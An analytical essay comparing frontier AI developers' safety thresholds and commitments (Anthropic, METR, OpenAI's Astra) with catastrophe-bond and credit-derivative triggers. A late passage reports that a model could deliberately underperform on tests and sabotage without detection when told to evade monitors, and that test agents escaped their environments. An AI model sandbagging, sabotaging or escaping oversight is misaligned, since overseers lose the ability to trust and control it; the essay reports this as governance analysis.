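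Redaction has turned out to matter more. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) had said the company could redact certain sensitive findings, but METR says the terms covered any non-public information.

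Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate reason, since helping rivals move faster could increase the very risk METR was assessing. But the same information is commercially valuable, and outsiders can't check how often the safety and commercial reasons coincide. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, because they can't repeat the analysis the way anyone with the Hurricane Center's table could for Patricia.

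### Who pays the evaluator

AIR Worldwide's other work for the World Bank mattered little because the bond contracts gave AIR almost no discretion. An AI evaluator has far more discretion, so its finances deserve more attention.

METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations made by their employees or at their direction, but it does use significant free access to their models. It still raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, is less strict. Transluce got 32 percent of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees. These donations had no conditions attached, and Transluce had done no paid evaluations as of the policy's last update. Publishing the percentages lets readers discount Transluce's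 findings, but it doesn't make Transluce less dependent on the donors.

Accenture's position is more awkward because of its financial ties to Anthropic. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of its coding tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither existed yet. A month later it wrote that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture doesn't seem to meet that standard, at least while Anthropic is paying for the evaluations.

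Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer needs the developer's permission for access. Anthropic chose METR and could presumably decline to renew the arrangement, which gives METR some reason to stay on good terms. A law guaranteeing access would remove that reason, as would having someone other than the developer choose from a pool of evaluators.

An evaluator's access still makes it much harder to slant the reading in some ways. In the spring, METR received only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees whose survey answers had implied a higher risk. An evaluator working in the same building could question those employees directly.

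## Who decides when the evidence is unclear?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the closest thing in its policy to an insurance trigger, because one way to meet it is for a rate to double. In August 2026 Anthropic estimated that rate at just under double. On 5 November METR estimated it at about double, and five days later Anthropic cited a forecast in declaring the threshold met. The public could not fully check any of these conclusions, because most of the evidence is confidential.

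### What counts as a doubling

Under Anthropic's policy, as amended in July 2026, models meet the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also meet it through a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the baseline rate.
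- It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general productivity.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

The baseline is the faster of two rates. One is the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to AI research. The other is the fastest rate it has observed under those conditions over at least three generations of models.

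A footnote defines doubling as a year in which AI makes as much progress as it would in two years at the baseline. In its example, a year of baseline progress multiplies compute by 3 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9, so a company progressing at double the rate would make an 81-fold gain in one year. More generally, if b is the yearly gain at the baseline and k is the multiple of the baseline rate, then

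yearly gain = b^k

Without the footnote, a reader could take "double" to mean twice the gain and look for an 18-fold improvement, which is only about 1.3 times the baseline rate. If compute still only triples each year, the whole speedup has to come from research, and algorithms have to improve 27-fold, three times their old rate, to reach 81.

Anthropic amended this threshold in April and again on 8 July. The July change dealt with cases where AI speeds up research but overall progress doesn't get faster. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace, but the threshold would not apply. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and in this case the trend might just continue.

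That reason is sensible, but the change took effect a week before 15 July, the date of the models Anthropic then assessed. Outsiders can't tell whether the earlier wording would have led to a different conclusion. In the same revision, Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Slightly less than two

According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought AI had become a key reason the faster pace was continuing.

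The confidential version was less reassuring. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR read both versions and calculated from the confidential figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Under the policy's illustrative baseline, that is a 76-fold yearly gain, compared with 81-fold at the threshold of 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and it was right, because nobody could measure this rate precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public wording was true of the estimate but did not show how close it was to the threshold.

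In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". This almost certainly means the doubling threshold itself, because the policy has no separate warning level for AI research. Anthropic says only that it may be sensible to add one. Zinner also takes METR to mean the policy's threshold, and notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not been crossed by 15 July.

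METR's two findings are compatible because the doubling threshold is meant to be reached before the danger arises. Faster research leaves less time to notice and fix later problems, but it isn't itself a catastrophe. In an insurer's terms, the threshold includes a safety buffer, although nobody has worked out how large it is.

Some of the other assessments that year could not have settled the question. In June, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Mythos 5 to be a "roughly on-trend" advance. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 described the model's effect on the company's research as "in line with current trends". A model can be on trend even when the trend has become twice as steep, so somebody has to compare the current trend with an older one to apply a threshold about acceleration.

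### How fast was Anthropic improving its models?

METR made that comparison in its own assessment, published on the same day as the review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews at Anthropic. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

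The evidence METR could publish is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The result depends on which models the analyst includes and how they fit a line to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a reader looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, without a lasting change in the rate. Adding the latest unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's published chart and found that a jump followed by a smaller acceleration also fitted well.

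| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay's version, after the jump | 1.63 |

The 95 percent interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 better reflects the overall uncertainty. The figure for all developers is lower, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

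Small differences matter this close to the threshold. dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old rate, a doubling would be about 30.5 points a year, a point and a half more. Two of the unreleased models on METR's chart share their dates with public models, and dprkay takes each pair to be different versions of the same model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, so the choice of version could matter about as much as the distance to the threshold. Mexico's MultiCat bond settled such choices years before Hurricane Patricia by naming the data source and the rule for reading it.

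Anthropic's policy sets a minimum period for the baseline but none for the doubling. It requires that the trend should lead to greater acceleration, which would probably exclude a single jump, but analysts with only a year of data can disagree about whether it shows a jump or a trend.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, as measured by its internal capabilities index. This doesn't contradict METR, which studied a different company using a different index. But if a law applied the same doubling rule to both companies and let each choose its index, any difference in their results could come partly from the indices.

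### How sure does anyone have to be?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the confidential evidence. Most of the researchers who had seen it leaned toward the view that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. Both could be right, since Cotra was writing in November and Anthropic could have crossed it in between. But they could also disagree because the policy sets no standard of proof.

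If we treat METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a probability distribution, with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale centred on 1.9, there is roughly a 40 percent chance that AECI was rising at least twice as fast as before. That would fall short if the threshold required a doubling to be more likely than not, but it would be far more than enough if the threshold worked like the "cannot rule out" rule behind Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's confidential statement in August that an acceleration above two seemed plausible would probably have met that standard too.

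A clause therefore needs to state both a threshold for the index and how confident people must be that it has been reached, such as 50 percent or 10 percent. The right confidence level depends on how burdensome the response is. Without one, two honest people who agree on every number can still disagree about whether the trigger has been met.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

Even if the doubling were certain, it would not meet Anthropic's threshold unless AI had plausibly caused a substantial part of it. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought other non-AI factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. METR considered that figure very uncertain, and according to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it. One of them said hiring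 was probably the largest factor.

Whether 80 percent is enough depends on the wording of the clause. Anthropic's policy requires only that a doubling of the pace of progress be "substantially attributable" to automation, which is a much easier test than requiring AI to double the pace by itself. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI's share of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have brought the pace to about 1.7. To pass the stricter test, the total would have to reach 2.25, where AI's share of the increase would be 1.0.

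The policy also leaves some causes unclassified. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through gains from reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. This isn't automation or any other factor the policy lists. Causes can also change over time. Hiring and new methods might start an acceleration that AI then sustains, and the policy doesn't specify which stage counts.

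Surveys of staff can't easily fill the gap. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. But it isn't necessarily inconsistent with a mere doubling of progress, as Cotra's calculation shows:

1. Progress comes from algorithms as well as compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
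2. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the faster pace might take a speed-up of about ten.

Cotra considers the result very uncertain, but it shows why a trigger set at "researchers are twice as productive" would apply long before progress had doubled. The policy's footnote warns against confusing the two.

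Parametric insurance mostly avoids questions of cause, but the credit derivatives industry accepted a question of cause to stop companies from staging defaults, as Hovnanian had. Anthropic has a similar reason to consider cause, since a doubling caused by hiring wouldn't have the same dangers. But if the danger lies in the speed itself, a drafter could presume that AI caused the acceleration and let the company try to show otherwise, much as the EU does with its compute threshold. Anthropic's word "plausible" comes close to such a presumption, but its shorter description of the same threshold refers to reasons that "likely" relate to automation, which sounds like a higher standard.

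### Meeting a threshold by forecast

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, so it had to describe its risks to investors in a prospectus. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph and the system card that came out between the second and the third:

- On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
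- On 9 November, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, it wrote that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
- On 10 November it told investors that it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The last two statements can both be true. The system card covered one model, which Anthropic thought was not close to replacing its research staff. In observations dating from 23 September, METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. The determination covered the pace of the whole company, and the words "or expect" allowed Anthropic to make it before the data showed a doubling.

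There is a good argument for allowing this. A benchmark can show an improvement only after the research behind it is done, and Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators. If safeguards take months to build, a company that waits for a clear doubling will finish them too late.

Outsiders can't tell what Anthropic forecast. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models. The policy also doesn't limit how far ahead a company may look when it forms an expectation. A company that expects steady acceleration could always expect a doubling eventually, so it can choose almost any date for its announcement. Anthropic might already have been able to justify a determination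 based on expectation in August.

A forecast can serve as a trigger if its author writes it so that others can score it later, which they can't do with a bare statement that a threshold has been met. Anthropic could have published, for example, "we think there is a 60 percent chance that AECI will rise by at least 31 points in the next twelve months". A single result wouldn't prove such a forecast wrong, but a series of forecasts would show whether the company tended to overestimate or underestimate. If publishing the figure would help rivals, the company could deposit it with an evaluator and release it a year later.

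The wording also leaves unclear what the determination applies to. Some of Anthropic's other commitments in the policy concern a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this threshold. But the 10 November announcement didn't identify such a model, and the previous day's system card had treated the newest released model as below the threshold. If a company can meet a trigger without any particular model meeting it, the required response shouldn't depend on identifying a model.

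### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

The disagreement about GPT-5.3-Codex was over what a clause in OpenAI's framework meant. OpenAI released the coding model in February 2026 and treated it as High for cyber capability, the first model to get that rating. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour that the framework required. If so, OpenAI might also have broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

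OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment, and concluded that the model lacked this autonomy.

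That month, Fortune reported that California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. At that point, the public had two readings of the clause and no official ruling on either.

The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring the safeguards whenever a model has High cyber capability. OpenAI reads it as requiring them only if the model also has long-range autonomy. As the World Bank's pandemic bonds showed, each extra condition prevents some false alarms but causes more missed events. Adding the autonomy condition may still be reasonable, since a model that can't act alone for long has fewer chances to do damage. But OpenAI had no accepted way to measure long-range autonomy. If doubt about autonomy counts as a lack of it, the framework requires less protection when less is known about a model. A fallback rule could reverse this by requiring the safeguards until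 the developer has shown that the model lacks long-range autonomy.

Courts in many places interpret unclear wording in an ordinary insurance policy against the insurer, because the insurer wrote it and could have made it clearer. This rule would have favoured the Midas Project's reading of OpenAI's framework, assuming the text was ambiguous. It would also give companies a reason to fix unclear clauses before they release a model.

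### How finance settles a disputed trigger

The parties to the MultiCat bond had very little to interpret after Hurricane Patricia because they had already agreed on a calculation agent, a data source and a time limit.

Credit default swaps are closer to Anthropic's threshold because somebody has to judge whether a company or government has defaulted in the required sense. Since 2009, regional "determinations committees" have made this judgment. A full committee has fifteen voting members, ten dealers and five investors. A market participant submits a question with public evidence, and the committee votes on it. A ruling that a default has occurred needs a majority of at least 80 percent, and if the members can't reach that majority, the question can go to three outside reviewers. The committees publish their decisions and how each member voted. A ruling applies to every standard contract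 on the same borrower.

On 1 March 2012 the European committee ruled unanimously that the evidence did not yet show that Greece's debt restructuring was an event that would trigger payment. Greece then used new legal powers to impose the restructuring terms on bondholders who had refused them, and on 9 March the committee ruled unanimously that this was such an event. Buyers of protection disliked the first ruling, but they got it quickly and could ask again when the facts changed.

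Committee members have an obvious conflict of interest because they trade the contracts they rule on. A bank may stand to gain or lose millions of dollars from its own vote. The high majority, the published votes and the outside reviewers limit the damage but don't remove the conflict. Members may also have positions on opposite sides, so one bank's bias can offset another's.

At Anthropic, nobody with an opposing interest has a vote. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides on risk together with the chief executive, also interprets the policy and helps to propose changes to it. After METR's assessment, Sam McCandlish, who holds the post, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". That is a fair summary of the evidence, but the policy has no rule for what to do when the evidence is this unclear. METR can publish a different conclusion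 but can't overrule Anthropic's.

A committee for AI thresholds would have trouble finding members without conflicts of interest, because most people who understand the evidence work for a developer, compete with one or depend on one for access. Rivals on a committee might vote against each other for commercial reasons, or be lenient with each other because they will face the same question later. A mixture of evaluators, government scientists and rival developers might still be better than one company's executives, just as a committee of conflicted banks is better than one bank ruling on its own contract. This is an inference from credit markets, and no AI company has tried such a committee.

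Deadlines would be harder to copy. METR published its view of the July models on 5 November, 113 days after the date its assessment covered. AIR needed nearly as long for Patricia, but the storm was over and its pressure couldn't change, whereas AI research continued while METR worked. Under the policy's illustrative numbers, a company progressing at double the baseline rate would make almost a fourfold gain in 113 days. A committee would therefore need a rule for the waiting period, and the EU's practice of keeping duties in force during a dispute is a good model.

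Publishing the reading would be much easier. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review, yet METR was able to publish the figure of 1.97, so confidentiality can't explain why the public report in August gave only "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic could have printed the estimate and its range beside the threshold without revealing how its researchers work. The policy requires each Risk Report to discuss whether the company has crossed a threshold, but these reports can be six months apart, and the policy sets no deadline for announcing a determination made in between. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page two days later, so anyone who wanted to know whether the trigger had been met had to read a prospectus.

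## What makes the promised response happen?

After AIR Worldwide ruled that Hurricane Patricia had met Mexico's trigger, Mexico didn't have to persuade anyone to pay the $50 million. The investors in the MultiCat bond had handed over their principal to a separate company in the Cayman Islands in 2012, so they couldn't withhold it.

Such a company exists only to hold the investors' money, usually in safe assets that are easy to sell, and to pay it out as the contract requires. If the sponsor (the party buying the protection) or any of the investors goes bankrupt, the money is still there. The World Bank issues Jamaica's bond directly, so Jamaica depends instead on the World Bank's credit, which is excellent.

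Neither side can change the terms alone. A sponsor that wants to make the trigger easier to meet needs the investors' consent, and they have no reason to agree without getting something in return.

An AI company that makes an if-then commitment writes the condition, decides whether a model has met it, bears most of the burden of responding, and can amend the text. Anthropic amended its commitments in February 2026, before it reached the thresholds that would have been most burdensome for it.

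### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

The promise had an exception from the start. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any developer on track to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to regulate.

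Version 3 dropped the language that implied a pause. It commits Anthropic to keeping its ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do. More demanding measures, such as security that could stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it will grade itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments.

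Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: the evidence about thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, American politics had turned against regulation, and companies might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. For the third reason, it cited a finding by the research institute RAND that stopping the most capable states from stealing weights was "currently not possible". Anthropic thought that keeping the old structure but defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to comply easily would defeat the purpose.

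Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, went further and argued that promising to pause even if rivals did not had been a mistake from the start. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build the required security in that time without something like a pause, perhaps for years. Some rivals were close behind and would have treated Anthropic's pause as an opportunity. A pause might still have been worthwhile if it had alarmed governments into acting, but Karnofsky expected the evidence to be ambiguous, which would make Anthropic look alarmist. Meanwhile, the prospect of a pause was putting pressure on the company's risk assessments.

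Karnofsky thought some future circumstances would justify a pause, but doubted that anyone could describe them well enough in advance to make a good commitment.

Insurers have the same difficulty, since they know that some of their triggers will turn out to be wrong. They can accept this partly because the loss from a mistake is capped. MultiCat's Class C investors could lose at most $100 million. Anthropic had promised to delay for as long as the safeguards took, with no limit, and a company is much more likely to abandon a promise like that when the cost becomes clear.

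Critics objected more to Anthropic breaking its old policy than to the new policy itself. Blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that people could easily have thought it was binding and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

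The critics have the stronger argument. Even if version 3 is a better policy, that doesn't help someone who relied on the earlier version when they took a job at Anthropic or decided that regulation could wait. People value a commitment because they can plan around it. Jamaica can plan its reserves around a catastrophe bond because investors can't decide in the third year that the bond was badly designed.

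GovAI's own view was mixed. Its researchers first reacted negatively, mainly because dropping the commitment made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. A report admitting to an unacceptable risk, they thought, wouldn't cause the same alarm as a pause. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they saw three options:

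- keep the commitment, pause, and fall behind;
- keep the commitment, then use the exception for rivals' behaviour;
- drop the commitment openly and publish more about the risks.

They preferred the last of these because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment nobody would keep. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its roadmap goals. That would be a modest form of collateral, since the company would have to commit resources before knowing whether it would need the results.

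### Clauses that depend on competitors

Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards than its basic ones if other developers do so or if it has a clear lead, according to GovAI. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they work better and the cost is similar.

Anthropic can also decide to go ahead with a risky model on the grounds that rivals already have similar models and its own adds little to the danger. In that case, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the Risk Report.

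OpenAI's framework lets a rival's behaviour lower the company's standard. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can reduce its own. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, and it can make the change only if:

- the overall risk of severe harm doesn't meaningfully increase;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
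- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support this.

Public acknowledgement is a valuable condition because it prevents OpenAI from retreating quietly. But OpenAI's advisory group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't apply these conditions there. A careless rival's models could therefore affect a decision even if OpenAI never invokes the clause.

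The condition about overall risk also protects less than it seems to. Suppose a careless developer's model creates a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and a second company would add 0.2 percentage points by relaxing its safeguards. The second company might reasonably call that a small increase. But if five companies reason the same way, together they add 1 percentage point and double the risk.

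These clauses also depend on facts that a developer can't easily observe. It knows little about its rivals' safeguards, and less about the models they use only internally. Catastrophe bonds have no similar clauses. Mexico's payment for Hurricane Patricia, for example, didn't depend on whether anyone else's bond had paid.

### What Anthropic had to do after 10 November

Anthropic declared on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. According to GovAI's description of version 3, the company's main duty was then to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap.

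Before February, the same kind of finding would have had far greater consequences. The old policy had a threshold for AI that compressed two years of progress into one. People at Anthropic generally understood that reaching it would require security against state-backed thieves, and Karnofsky thought building that security would take a pause. Anthropic dropped the requirement less than nine months before announcing that it had met the successor threshold.

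Some of the roadmap's goals suit the danger well. One is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs that an employee or a model is behaving badly, which is a sensible precaution if models are doing much of a company's research. Anthropic can revise the goals, though it has said it will try not to weaken one just because it has failed to meet it.

Anthropic did hold back new models in November, but because of hacking, a danger for which its policy has no threshold. In August, by contrast, the company had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The November delay shows that Anthropic is willing to give up some revenue for safety, but not that the threshold can make it do so.

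### What OpenAI did when a model became Critical

OpenAI's framework has a stricter rule. If a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Astra was the first model to test this rule.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in | Stopped its models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored this work in stages; paused some training for two weeks |
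| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability, and paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run of one kind was on hold and that many Astra workloads were still paused |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
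| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI paused some of Astra's development but never all of it. Whether it broke its own rule depends on when the duty to halt began. If the duty began when Astra acquired the ability, OpenAI should have stopped all development by early August, unless it had already specified adequate safeguards. If it began with the formal rating on 1 September, OpenAI didn't have to halt development, because it judged the safeguards sufficient that same day.

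MultiCat's parties had no such problem because the contract tied the payment to the storm. AIR made its ruling in February 2016, two months after the bond's risk period had ended, but the storm's pressure in October still determined what Mexico received. A company that can choose when to declare a threshold met can build its safeguards first and declare afterwards. This is good in that the safeguards are then ready, but it also means the halt may never take effect, however long the model has been dangerous.

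Outsiders also had no written Critical standard to check. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached this level, but it rated Astra under the old text. In the rating announcement, OpenAI said the safeguards had to stop criminals from misusing Astra and catch unauthorised actions by the model itself, but the framework had never set a passing score.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported results from a test it built from the hardest tasks in the exercise that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56 percent of the simulations, while Astra never did.

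On the other hand, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. This is a serious weakness, since monitoring was one of the safeguards that justified the release. OpenAI may have been right that the remaining risk was acceptable, but a promise of "sufficient" safeguards doesn't specify what is owed, just as an insurance policy wouldn't if it promised a "sufficient" payment.

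Still, OpenAI reported that the response caused long delays to its research, and it estimated that its new monitoring system needed about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. In *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) thought this might be the first time a leading company had slowed down because of what its own AI could do.

The episode is some evidence against the view of Karnofsky, who wrote in February that he didn't believe any leading company would slow its development significantly because of such a policy. But the delay lasted only weeks, and the framework may not have been the main cause. OpenAI had just suffered the Hugging Face break-in, and its September account links the two-week training pause to that incident. Constantin reports that OpenAI's test agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in three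 weeks. These incidents gave OpenAI good reasons to slow down even without a framework.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes and bars it from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is doing so. The law doesn't stop a developer from weakening a commitment, but a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

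The penalties vary a great deal between jurisdictions.

| Law | Largest penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The state attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The state attorney general |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission |

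For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine is $1 million, or 0.01 percent of revenue, and the EU's is $300 million. If delaying a model costs the company $5 million a day, paying California's maximum for a single violation is cheaper than waiting five hours. A court might find several violations, and the bad publicity could cost more than the fine, but the fine alone would deter very little. The European Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, which a company would probably fear more than a fine.

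It is also unclear which promises the law covers. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. The document leaves practices that go beyond legal requirements to the company's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic likewise has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

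The voluntary and legal documents can also define danger differently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. SB 53's definition of a catastrophe starts at more than 50 people or $1 billion. The law's definition is much broader, but the most demanding response, a halt to development at the Critical level, is in the voluntary document. A court might decide that SB 53 covers that document too, but a developer could argue that it had published the halt as a voluntary extra.

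The ban on misleading statements may be more useful here, because a company could violate it by falsely claiming to follow its policy, even though the policy is voluntary. Anthropic also faces securities law now that its prospectus discusses the threshold. Investors who lose money because of a false statement in a prospectus can sue for damages far above $1 million. But securities law protects people who buy the shares, and Anthropic could satisfy it by accurately warning that it might release a dangerous model.

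### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Reti and Weil, writing in AI Frontiers, propose committing money to AI risks in advance through a bond structured like a hurricane bond. An AI developer would sponsor the bond, and a specified AI disaster would trigger it.

The bond is also meant to make disasters less likely. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depended on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", an independent score for its safety practices. Reti and Weil think existing evaluators such as METR could supply much of the material for this index, and that governments could make the cover a condition of a licence.

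They estimate the size of a first market from what developers might pay:

1. Suppose that each of five large developers can afford about $10 million a year, or $50 million between them.
2. Investors want 10 to 14 percent of their money each year.
3. Dividing $50 million by 14 percent gives about $350 million of cover, and dividing it by 10 percent gives $500 million.

Reti and Weil hope that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

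At the initial size, the incentive to be safe would be weak. Suppose each developer has $100 million of cover, and the safest pays 10 percent of that a year while the riskiest pays 14 percent. The riskiest developer would then save $4 million a year by becoming as safe as the safest. Reti and Weil say leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, so $4 million wouldn't change much. Cover of $1 billion for each developer would raise the saving to $40 million, which might be enough to change what they do.

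Insurance can reduce harm despite moral hazard, but that depends on the insurer being able to see what precautions a customer takes and charge accordingly. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, finds an encouraging precedent in nuclear power, where insurers have studied the causes of accidents, monitored plants and advised on prevention. Trout proposes making AI developers liable for catastrophes whether or not they were negligent, and requiring them to insure against that liability. Together, these rules would address a weakness in a voluntary bond, since a developer that expects to escape liability, or to go bankrupt before paying in full, has little reason to buy cover.

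Investors like hurricane bonds partly because storms have little to do with the stock market. An AI disaster would probably cause AI shares to crash, which gives investors a reason to hesitate over an AI bond. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset their losses by also betting against technology shares. That might work for a specialised fund, but the bet costs money in ordinary years, so investors would ask for a higher return on the bond. The risk of a crash would therefore mostly make the bond more expensive to issue. It wouldn't stop the bond from paying, provided the separate company held its money in something safer than technology shares.

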